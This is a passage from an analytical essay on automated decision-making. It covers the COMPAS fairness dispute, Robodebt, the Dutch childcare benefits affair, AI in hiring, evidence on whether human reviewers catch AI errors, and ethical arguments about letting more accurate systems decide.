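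The groups may also differ less than they appear to, because COMPAS's critics and defenders both relied on police and court records of new offences. If officers are more likely to arrest people in group A for the same behaviour, that group's base rate will look too high. A score could then have equal predictive value for both groups when predicting arrests, but not when predicting crimes.

A developer can calculate which combinations of error rates are possible, but that skill doesn't entitle it to decide which group should bear more of the errors. It also has a commercial interest in choosing the standard that makes its product look best. If each judge made the choice, a defendant's treatment would depend on which judge he got. The choice should therefore belong to a legislature or another body that answers to the public, and the error rates for each group should be published before the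 choice is made. Courts should still be able to strike down the body's choice, because a majority may care too little about errors that fall on a minority.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software than any of these scores but did far more harm. It was meant to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. A person's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight, but the scheme spread her annual income from tax records evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

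A student might earn A$26,000 in a six-month job, then receive a benefit for six months while earning nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income appears to be A$1,000 a fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for the benefit, the robodebt scheme calculates that she must repay all of it, even though she reported her earnings truthfully. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that averaging worked especially badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

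The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

Robodebt continued for years after its fault became known. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the meantime, a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method and several oversight agencies looked into the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The organisation also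 notes that some people could not respond to the scheme's letters because of disability or distress. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled debts based on averaging.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes recommendations that help to explain why these warnings had so little effect. Officials who leave legal advice as a draft would have to record why. Departments would have to bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior staff, and the tribunal's successor would have to publish them. If only the claimant and a few officials read a ruling, it can cancel her debt while the department keeps using the same method to produce thousands of others.

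The software divided each annual income correctly, so better programming would not have prevented the student's false debt. The fault lay with the institution, whose officials chose a rule that could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight, used it without adequate legal authority, left people to disprove the result, and kept using it after tribunals had rejected it. Automation made these failures worse by letting the government issue debts faster than its staff could have investigated them.

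### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the software was also at fault. The tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019, according to early official estimates. From 2013, it used a model that learned from past cases to rate the risk that an application was wrong or fraudulent. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores without learning why they had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

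The penalty ruined many families. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

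The model's use of nationality was a fault in the software, though people had chosen that input and approved the model. This fault made foreign parents more likely to be investigated. Removing nationality would have spread the investigations more fairly, but any family the model selected would still have faced the same penalty for a small mistake. Some parents had also come under suspicion without the model, because of the childcare agency they used. The tax authority, the legislators and the courts were therefore responsible for the penalty, the presumption of fraud and the failure to listen to parents.

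An official looked at the applications that the model selected, but human involvement alone did not protect these families. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the whole problem either, because a model can correctly identify a mistake in an application and still contribute to an injustice if the authority treats every mistake as fraud. Before an agency introduces such software, it should check what happens to people the software wrongly flags and how the agency will find out about these errors.

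### Interviewing job applicants

The most careful evidence on hiring concerns AI that gathers information for a human recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a telephone-style interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and offered a third group the choice. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

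Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by humans. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite, according to Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of the paper. The retention and productivity results make it more likely that the extra people hired were suitable. The increase in offers alone might only have shown that recruiters were more generous when they read the AI's interviews.

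Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement partly to the AI's consistency. It covered the relevant topics more regularly than the many human interviewers did, while still adapting its questions to each applicant. This fits the older finding that formulas beat experts partly because formulas treat every case alike. But in this experiment the AI gathered better information and people still made the hiring decisions, so the result is not evidence that the AI would have chosen better employees than the recruiters did.

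eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Applicants found the AI less natural, yet nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it. The recruitment company owned the AI agent and had an interest in its success. The results also may not apply to jobs where applicants expect to discuss their experience in depth.

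Adding an AI interview can also change who stays in the applicant pool. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring process in which applicants had to complete a 30- to 40-minute AI interview before a recruiter saw the resulting report. Only about a quarter of those invited finished it. Some of the others may have lost interest, but some may have lacked a quiet room or spare time. An employer that looked only at the people who finished would miss any good applicants who dropped out because of the interview.

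### Screening résumés

Employers give software more power when they let it reject applicants before anyone reads their résumés. Researchers can test such software for bias by changing only the name on a résumé. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five LLMs score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. The models tended to give women higher scores and Black men lower scores than white men with similar qualifications. With a plausible cutoff score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If 10,000 qualified Black men applied, a drop of two percentage points would mean 200 fewer of them were hired.

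The direction of the bias can change with the setting. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, led models to favour Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in how often they recommended an interview. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed once these details were added. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published audit of the same model and has to test it with its own job descriptions and instructions, and again whenever the developer updates it.

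A fair comparison also requires measuring discrimination by human recruiters. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. That is similar to the penalty for Black men in the audit by An and colleagues, though that audit measured a model's scores rather than employers' replies. Replacing recruiters with an LLM might therefore leave the amount of discrimination roughly unchanged, or shift it to different people. An employer can check the software for discrimination much more easily than it can check its staff, because it can run thousands of matched résumés through the software in an afternoon.

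Software that passed this test might still choose badly, because swapping names shows only whether it treats equally qualified people alike. To find out whether it recognises good employees, an employer would have to hire some applicants it would have rejected.

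## Whether human review catches AI errors

Courts, employers and government agencies often compromise on AI decisions by having the AI system recommend and a person decide. Responses to the Quinnipiac question about medical scans showed that this arrangement is popular.

Using human review to guard against AI errors assumes that the reviewer can tell when the system is wrong. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from the software does not make decisions more accurate, and one who overrules it without good reason may make them less accurate. Researchers have tested this assumption in several hundred experiments.

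### Augmentation and synergy

Human augmentation means that people perform better with AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means that people with AI perform better than either the people or the AI alone. Suppose radiologists find 80% of tumours by themselves and 85% with software, while the software alone finds 90%. The software has augmented the radiologists, but there is no synergy, because giving them the final say means missing tumours the software would have found.

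If a doctor has to make every diagnosis anyway, her hospital needs to know whether the software improves her work. If she is there only to catch the software's errors, the hospital needs to know how well the software does without her.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64). If performance follows a bell curve, someone with AI would outperform someone without it about 67% of the time. But the combination did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (synergy, g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input,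 as they do in the usual compromise between human and AI decision-making.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, which includes LLMs. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. The update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is the same, with g = 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy.

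The synergy figure is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each step of the automated process. Even if a sample that small contained no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. They also had a second AI agent from a different model family check the work, but different LLMs often make the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 analysis is reassuring because people did that analysis by hand.

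Both analyses may make synergy look slightly rarer than it is. They compare people and AI working together with whichever scored higher alone in the experiment, and a high score is sometimes partly luck. The results also vary so widely that an average cannot predict what will happen in a particular office.

### When a reviewer improves the result

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the variation with an experiment in which people did different tasks with equally accurate AI.

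| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong about 27 of 100 hotel reviews. People changed four more of its right answers than of its wrong ones. With the birds, their changes produced a net gain of 17 right answers, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors there.

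Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject. The rest of their 2024 analysis fits this explanation. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), so human review tended to fail in the cases where an organisation has most reason to use AI.

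A little algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s

A reviewer might correct 60% of an AI system's wrong answers and mistakenly change 4% of its right ones. If the system is right 73% of the time, she corrects about 16 errors in every 100 cases and introduces about three, raising accuracy to 86%. If the system is right 95% of the time, she corrects three errors and introduces about four, so accuracy falls to 94%. The better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. An agency that tested its reviewers on an old version of its software therefore can't assume that they will make a new version more accurate.

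This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the reviewer's corrections keep people from losing their homes, and the errors she introduces only delay a payment, her work is worth a small loss of accuracy.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's error that one could have recognised. It is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows what the person would have decided without the machine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded both the unaided decision and the final one. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 written questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer with passages from the medical sources it had used, and could then change their own.

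Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the other 17 of 48 cases. They did not defer to the LLM blindly, but those 17 cases showed automation bias, since they had just answered those questions correctly.

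In the published counts, the LLM was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so it did better alone than the physicians did with its help. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the LLM was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. In 61 of those 67, their first answer was wrong and they did not accept the LLM's correction. They therefore lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The American doctors who wrote treatment plans with GPT-5.4 also left out many of its good recommendations.

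The comparison probably makes the LLM look better than it is. The questions came from public collections that the LLM may have seen in training, and the researchers kept only those for which it had found enough source material. The physicians also had no patient to examine.

The cited passages had a strong and mixed association with what the physicians did.

| | Physician thought a source supported the LLM | Physician thought no source did |
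|---|---|---|
| Adopted the LLM's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the LLM was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Many developers show sources so that users can check an answer. But a busy reader may take a passage as proof when it discusses the right disease without establishing the right treatment. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources at random, so the table can't establish that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong answers are also based on only 48 decisions.

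### Cadets and the public

Some people resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also young and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

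In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, but this made almost no difference to the public.

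The result is consistent with training protecting against automation bias, but it doesn't establish that it does, because the training wasn't randomly assigned. The cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The study is better evidence for a difference in how often the groups follow bad advice than for how often they refuse good advice.

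### The case against relying on reviewers

Many government rules provide for human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

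Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

He then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes faulty software acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff see a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. The county defended the tool by saying that it had few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own judgement. That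 defence would be weak if the workers couldn't recognise a bad score.

Required review can also shift blame to the reviewer. Suppose a benefits officer has to review 200 software recommendations in an eight-hour day, so she has less than two and a half minutes for each. When the software wrongly stops a family's payments, the agency can point out that an officer approved the decision, and the supplier can add that she was free to disagree. She takes the blame for an error she had little time to find, and neither the agency nor the supplier has much reason to fix the software.

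One reply to Green is that he is too pessimistic about reviewers. He acknowledges an evaluation in which Allegheny staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges made fewer unnecessary demands for cash than the risk formula would have. People were also good at correcting the AI on images of birds. Reviewers can succeed when they have information the system lacks. For example, a worker who takes a call about a child may hear things that are missing from the county's records. These cases show that review can work, but an agency still has to find out whether its own reviewers have such information.

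Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. A claimant may want to explain her situation to someone who can respond, and an official can notice that a rule produces an absurd result. These are good reasons to involve people, but they support having an official talk with the claimant more than having one sign off on her file without speaking to her. A right to request review afterwards does not fully meet these needs either. As Green points out, it leaves people to seek help after the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

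Green wants agencies to justify in writing why software suits the decision, and to show evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the software. The objection that removing reviewers would leave people at the mercy of software therefore doesn't apply to his proposal.

If officials currently make more mistakes than the software and its reviewers would, that proposal leaves people to suffer from those mistakes while the agency gathers evidence. An agency could shorten the wait by testing its reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, including some the software got wrong. The test would measure what share of the software's errors they catch and what share of its correct answers they wrongly change. The agency could then run a small trial. The criticism is therefore strong against any agency that offers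 the mere presence of a reviewer as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to dismiss reviewers who have passed such a test.

### Warnings about error

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictured tissue samples had more dark or light cells, as if diagnosing a disease. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about one sample in six, always on samples with the same mixture of cells.

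In the first experiment, students misjudged 13% of the samples the AI got wrong if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. Only the difference between the 13% and 29% groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted task. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors reduced mistakes from about 30% to 17%.

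The third experiment repeated the second and added people who worked without AI.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | While the AI advised | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about AI errors | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made no significant difference while people were receiving the AI's advice. They could do the task almost perfectly alone, but made about eight times as many errors on these samples with the AI's help. Some kept making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped, although those who had read the warning no longer differed significantly from people who had never received the advice.

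A warning takes almost no effort, so an office may as well give one, but it shouldn't rely on warnings to prevent errors. The lasting effect is a problem for any plan that relies on experienced reviewers, because people who work with a biased system for years may come to share its bias. However, the participants were not experts, and a doctor diagnosing a real disease would have more evidence than the colour of cells.

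### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers might think more independently if they had to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using an LLM on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disease. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it after seeing the LLM's suggestions. Another three junior specialists and three less experienced doctors saw the suggestions from the start.

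The two groups of specialists were similarly accurate. Those who judged first gave the right main diagnosis in 48% to 56% of cases, and those who saw the suggestions at once did so in 45% to 60%. Surprisingly, the specialists who judged first agreed more closely with the LLM. On a scale where 1 means that a doctor was right and wrong on exactly the same cases as the LLM, they scored between 0.72 and 0.88, and the others scored between 0.29 and 0.75.

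Doctors who have finished their own analysis may treat the LLM's answer as a correction to accept or reject, while those who see the answer from the start may use it as one more piece of information. But the groups were very small and made up of different doctors, whose habits could also explain the gap. Even in the skin-disease study, where physicians always answered first, they abandoned 17 correct answers.

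Having doctors judge first gives the hospital a record of what they would have decided alone, which it needs to count how many errors they catch and how many the AI introduces. It can also limit what the AI can change. In the British breast-screening study, for instance, the software could prompt a second look but could not lead the first readers to overlook a cancer they had already seen.

### Dividing the work

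In most experiments, the person and the AI both make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between two answers. Another approach is to give each the part of the task it does better. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average synergy was small (g = 0.22), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results for both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

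In the hiring experiment in the Philippines, AI did the interviews and recruiters made the decisions. The AI gave no verdict, so the recruiters did not have to guess whether it was right. They still depended on the AI to ask the right questions, and a fault in the interviews could have misled them without their noticing.

Dividing work between software and people is harder when the parts depend on each other. A benefits office could let software calculate a claimant's income and leave the decision on hardship to an official. If the software misreads a payslip, the official may judge the hardship carefully but use the wrong income. To catch the error, she would need to see the payslip as well as the total.

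### Sending uncertain cases to people

An office can also let the software decide the cases in which it is most confident and give the rest to staff. This improves accuracy only if staff do better than the software on the cases they receive. The model in the earlier example got 780 of its 800 most confident answers right and 120 of the other 200, for a total of 900. If staff get 150 of those 200 right, the office makes 930 correct decisions. If they get only 110 right, it makes 890, fewer than if the model had decided every case. Cases that are hard for software may also be hard for people, so the office has to measure how accurate its staff are on these cases in particular.

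The arrangement gives reviewers more time for each file. The benefits officer who had under two and a half minutes for each of 200 files would have 12 minutes for each of 40.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial, software chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and the results were good. But the software sorted mammograms by the risk of cancer rather than by its own uncertainty, and a radiologist still looked at every one. The trial therefore supports using software to direct people's attention, but it does not show whether they can safely ignore the cases the software is sure about.

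In the example, 20 of the 800 confident answers are wrong, and no reviewer will see them. Staff could check a random 100 of the 800, but they would find only two or three errors on average, and the other people whose cases the model got wrong would not be helped. If a fault raised the model's error rate on these cases to 10%, however, the sample would contain about ten errors, which would give the office good reason to stop and investigate.

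## Whether the more accurate decision-maker should decide

Reviewers often miss an AI system's errors and sometimes add their own. If the system is also more accurate than the staff, it may seem best to let it decide alone. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Errors in this kind of decision seriously harm people.
2. The AI system makes fewer or less costly errors than the people available.
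3. Handing over the decision loses nothing of comparable weight.

If all three are true, the system should decide. The complaint about double standards was about how many errors people should tolerate from machines. In this argument, losses other than errors can also count, but anyone who claims such a loss has to explain why it outweighs the errors avoided.

### The argument at full strength

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 5% of them wrong, and its software would get 3% wrong. Leaving the decisions to officials then means 2,000 more mistakes a year, some of which cause families to lose their homes. Defenders of the officials have to name a benefit to claimants other than accuracy and show that it outweighs these extra mistakes.

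*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Having a person make that choice does not help a family whose defective pipe stays in the ground.

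The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a co-author of *Noise*, is a prominent defender of the argument. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), he points out that algorithms use statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, so they can counteract people's biases as well as their inconsistency. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives an example from the New York bail study. Judges did badly with the riskiest defendants because they gave too much weight to the present charge, a tendency called "Current Offense Bias". A judge with this bias might release a dangerous defendant because his latest arrest was for something minor.

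Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, either through their inputs or through what they have to predict. He has said that the moral case for using an algorithm "starts to look really strong" if lives are at stake and it reduces both noise and bias. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he would weigh costs against benefits for each use. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai likewise want officials to proceed case by case and look for demonstrable improvements over current practice.

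Some bioethicists extend the argument to systems that nobody can explain. They hold that patients are safer with a well-tested system of this kind than with a less accurate one that people understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons, by contrast, had a convincing explanation for why removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but trials later showed that they were wrong.

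Critics answer that a system can be more accurate in tests without benefiting patients more. A doctor who can't see what a recommendation is based on may ignore it when it is right or apply it to the wrong problem, so a slightly less accurate system that she understands may help patients more. This is a strong argument about systems that advise doctors, but a weaker one about systems that decide alone, because their results depend less on whether a doctor understands them.

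### Whether there is an error to count

The second premise needs a standard of correctness. A court can find out whether a released defendant returned to court, but nobody can find out whether four years was the just sentence for a robbery. Software can remove the random variation in judges' sentences, but its own sentences may all be too long, and nobody can measure that bias without knowing the right sentence.

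Huq, who is otherwise sympathetic to machine decisions, thinks machine learning will be unsuited to ethical questions for the foreseeable future. He also warns that some systems have no sound measure of what they are supposed to predict, such as how much a teacher contributes to her pupils' progress. Software could still supply the factual parts of a sentencing decision, and consistency has some value even where no answer is correct. But neither point shows that software sentences offenders more accurately than a judge does.

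A good track record may also not carry over to a new use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. The model predicted deaths among patients who received the usual treatment, so a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home without that treatment would have sent home people who badly needed care.

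Handing over a decision can cut off the kind of evidence that justified handing it over. A lender whose software decides alone can't tell whether the software has begun to refuse good applicants, because only people who receive loans can show whether they repay them (the problem of selective labels). The lender could find out by lending to a small random sample of those the software would refuse. A court could hardly test its software by releasing dangerous defendants at random. The second premise is therefore easiest to establish, and to keep checking, for frequent decisions with a clear outcome that somebody records whichever way the decision goes.

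### Reasons and the chance to contest them

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to challenge such decisions, modeled on due process, the legal principle that a government must treat people fairly before it takes something from them.

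It is much easier for people to challenge a decision if they know the reason for it. An applicant who hears only that she scored 38 out of 100 doesn't know what to prove. If she hears "our records show a conviction in 2011", she can prove that the conviction belongs to someone else.

Defenders of accuracy point out that the reasons people give are not always genuine, since an official can refuse someone she dislikes and find a respectable reason afterwards. Huq adds that governments often give no reasons at all. The United States Supreme Court, for example, usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case. He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. But that is little help to someone like Taylor, because the designers' reason for checking criminal records can't explain why the software flagged the wrong woman.

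Language models create a different problem, because they can write reasons for any outcome. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend a ruling and write the analysis, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed with it and revise it if they didn't. The department would investigate any discrepancy, so agreeing would be much less trouble than disagreeing.

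A claimant could still use the text to contest the ruling, for instance by showing that it misquotes her testimony. But the text would not prove that anyone had thought about her case, or even that it described what led the tool to its recommendation.

Better design can meet much of this objection. If the law sets an income limit, software can show the limit, the income figure it used and the payslip the figure came from, perhaps more reliably than a tired official would. A trained classifier's decision is harder to contest, because an applicant can correct her own data but can't do much about a pattern in the records of thousands of strangers. The need for reasons therefore supports choosing systems that can give them and providing a quick route to someone who can reverse the result, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the first decision.

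### Judging the individual case

Even an accurate system with good reasons might fail to treat someone as an individual. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can provide this. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes the related claim that, in courts, predictions drawn from whole populations conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

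But a probation officer who thinks "men like him usually come back" is also making a statistical judgement, from a smaller sample. Huq sees no general objection to using statistical evidence in predictions, since governments already rely on it when they require everyone to wear a seat belt. The comparison is imperfect, because a seat-belt law puts the same small burden on everyone, while a high risk score can lead to one man being jailed.

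Huq finds the objection more plausible when a decision concerns what someone did in the past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen shows.

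Suppose 90% of people with a certain pattern in their bank records have committed fraud. If a court convicts a man on the pattern alone, it would have convicted him even if he had been one of the innocent 10%. Huq thinks the main harm is to deterrence, which is the state's concern rather than the individual's. That seems too narrow, because an innocent man has a complaint of his own if nothing he did or didn't do could have affected the verdict.

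Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, applies this concern to punishment, drawing on the philosopher Renee Jorgensen. Sabera argues that tools such as COMPAS infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate won't fix this. The argument relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. Adding two years to a sentence because people with similar records reoffend is punishment for something the prisoner has not done. The same is true if a judge adds the two years on a hunch, so the argument counts against punishing people on the basis of predictions, whoever makes them.

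Binns sees two difficulties with his proposal. Individual judgement can conflict with consistency, and an organisation may give it to only some people. If an agency sends only close cases to officials, a woman whom the software rejects with high confidence gets no individual judgement, though her situation may be the most unusual.

It has also become harder to claim that only people can judge a case on its merits. Older software considered a fixed list of inputs, but an LLM can read a tenant's letter about her time in hospital and take it into account. It may also react to details that should make no difference, as the models in NOHARM did. If a future model ignored such details, Binns's claim would need a basis other than ability. One possible basis is that people are entitled to be judged by someone who could find herself in their place.

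### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because the maker or operator could have predicted and controlled what it did. Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience, they may be able to do neither. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon killed surrendering soldiers, its programmers would not have intended this and might not have been able to foresee it, its commander would not have ordered it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons if nobody could fairly be held responsible for their killings.

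The best answer to the objection that nobody is responsible for a machine's mistakes is that somebody chose to use the machine. A hospital that knows its software misses 2% of strokes can't claim to be surprised when the software misses one. The law can also make the hospital pay whether or not anyone was careless, so that the patient doesn't have to prove who was at fault. A grieving family may still want someone to blame and find nobody, but that can also happen when a careful doctor makes a mistake.

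This answer fails if no one can estimate how often the system will be wrong, because then the hospital doesn't know what risk it is accepting. Responsibility is therefore a strong objection to untested systems and to agents that may act outside their instructions. It is a weaker objection to a system with a known error rate and an owner who has agreed to pay for its errors.

### Legitimacy and public control

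In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher asks whether governments have the right to impose decisions that citizens can't understand. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He concentrates on the worry that nobody can follow a system's reasoning, which he separates from the worry that officials collect data secretly.

Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. But respectful treatment alone would not justify a process that clearly led to bad decisions.

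Danaher builds on an argument that the philosopher David Estlund described as a threat to democracy. According to this argument, some public decisions are better than others, and some people are better at recognising which. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have most of the authority. Danaher applies the same reasoning to software. As software performs better, the case for giving it authority grows stronger, but citizens may become less able to understand or influence the decisions that affect them. Human reviewers may not help, because they may be no better than anyone else at understanding a complex system. Danaher doubts that societies can resist this development or adapt to it without risking other things they value.

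Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such obligations in the same sense that human rulers do, so Volkov thinks critics need a different basis for their objection.

This reply is stronger against a hypothetical algorithm that governs alone than against a ministry that uses one. If a minister owes claimants a justification, she still owes it when she uses software to decide their claims. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, trace the legitimacy of American agencies to public faith in their expertise. An agency that can't explain its own software will find it hard to claim that expertise.

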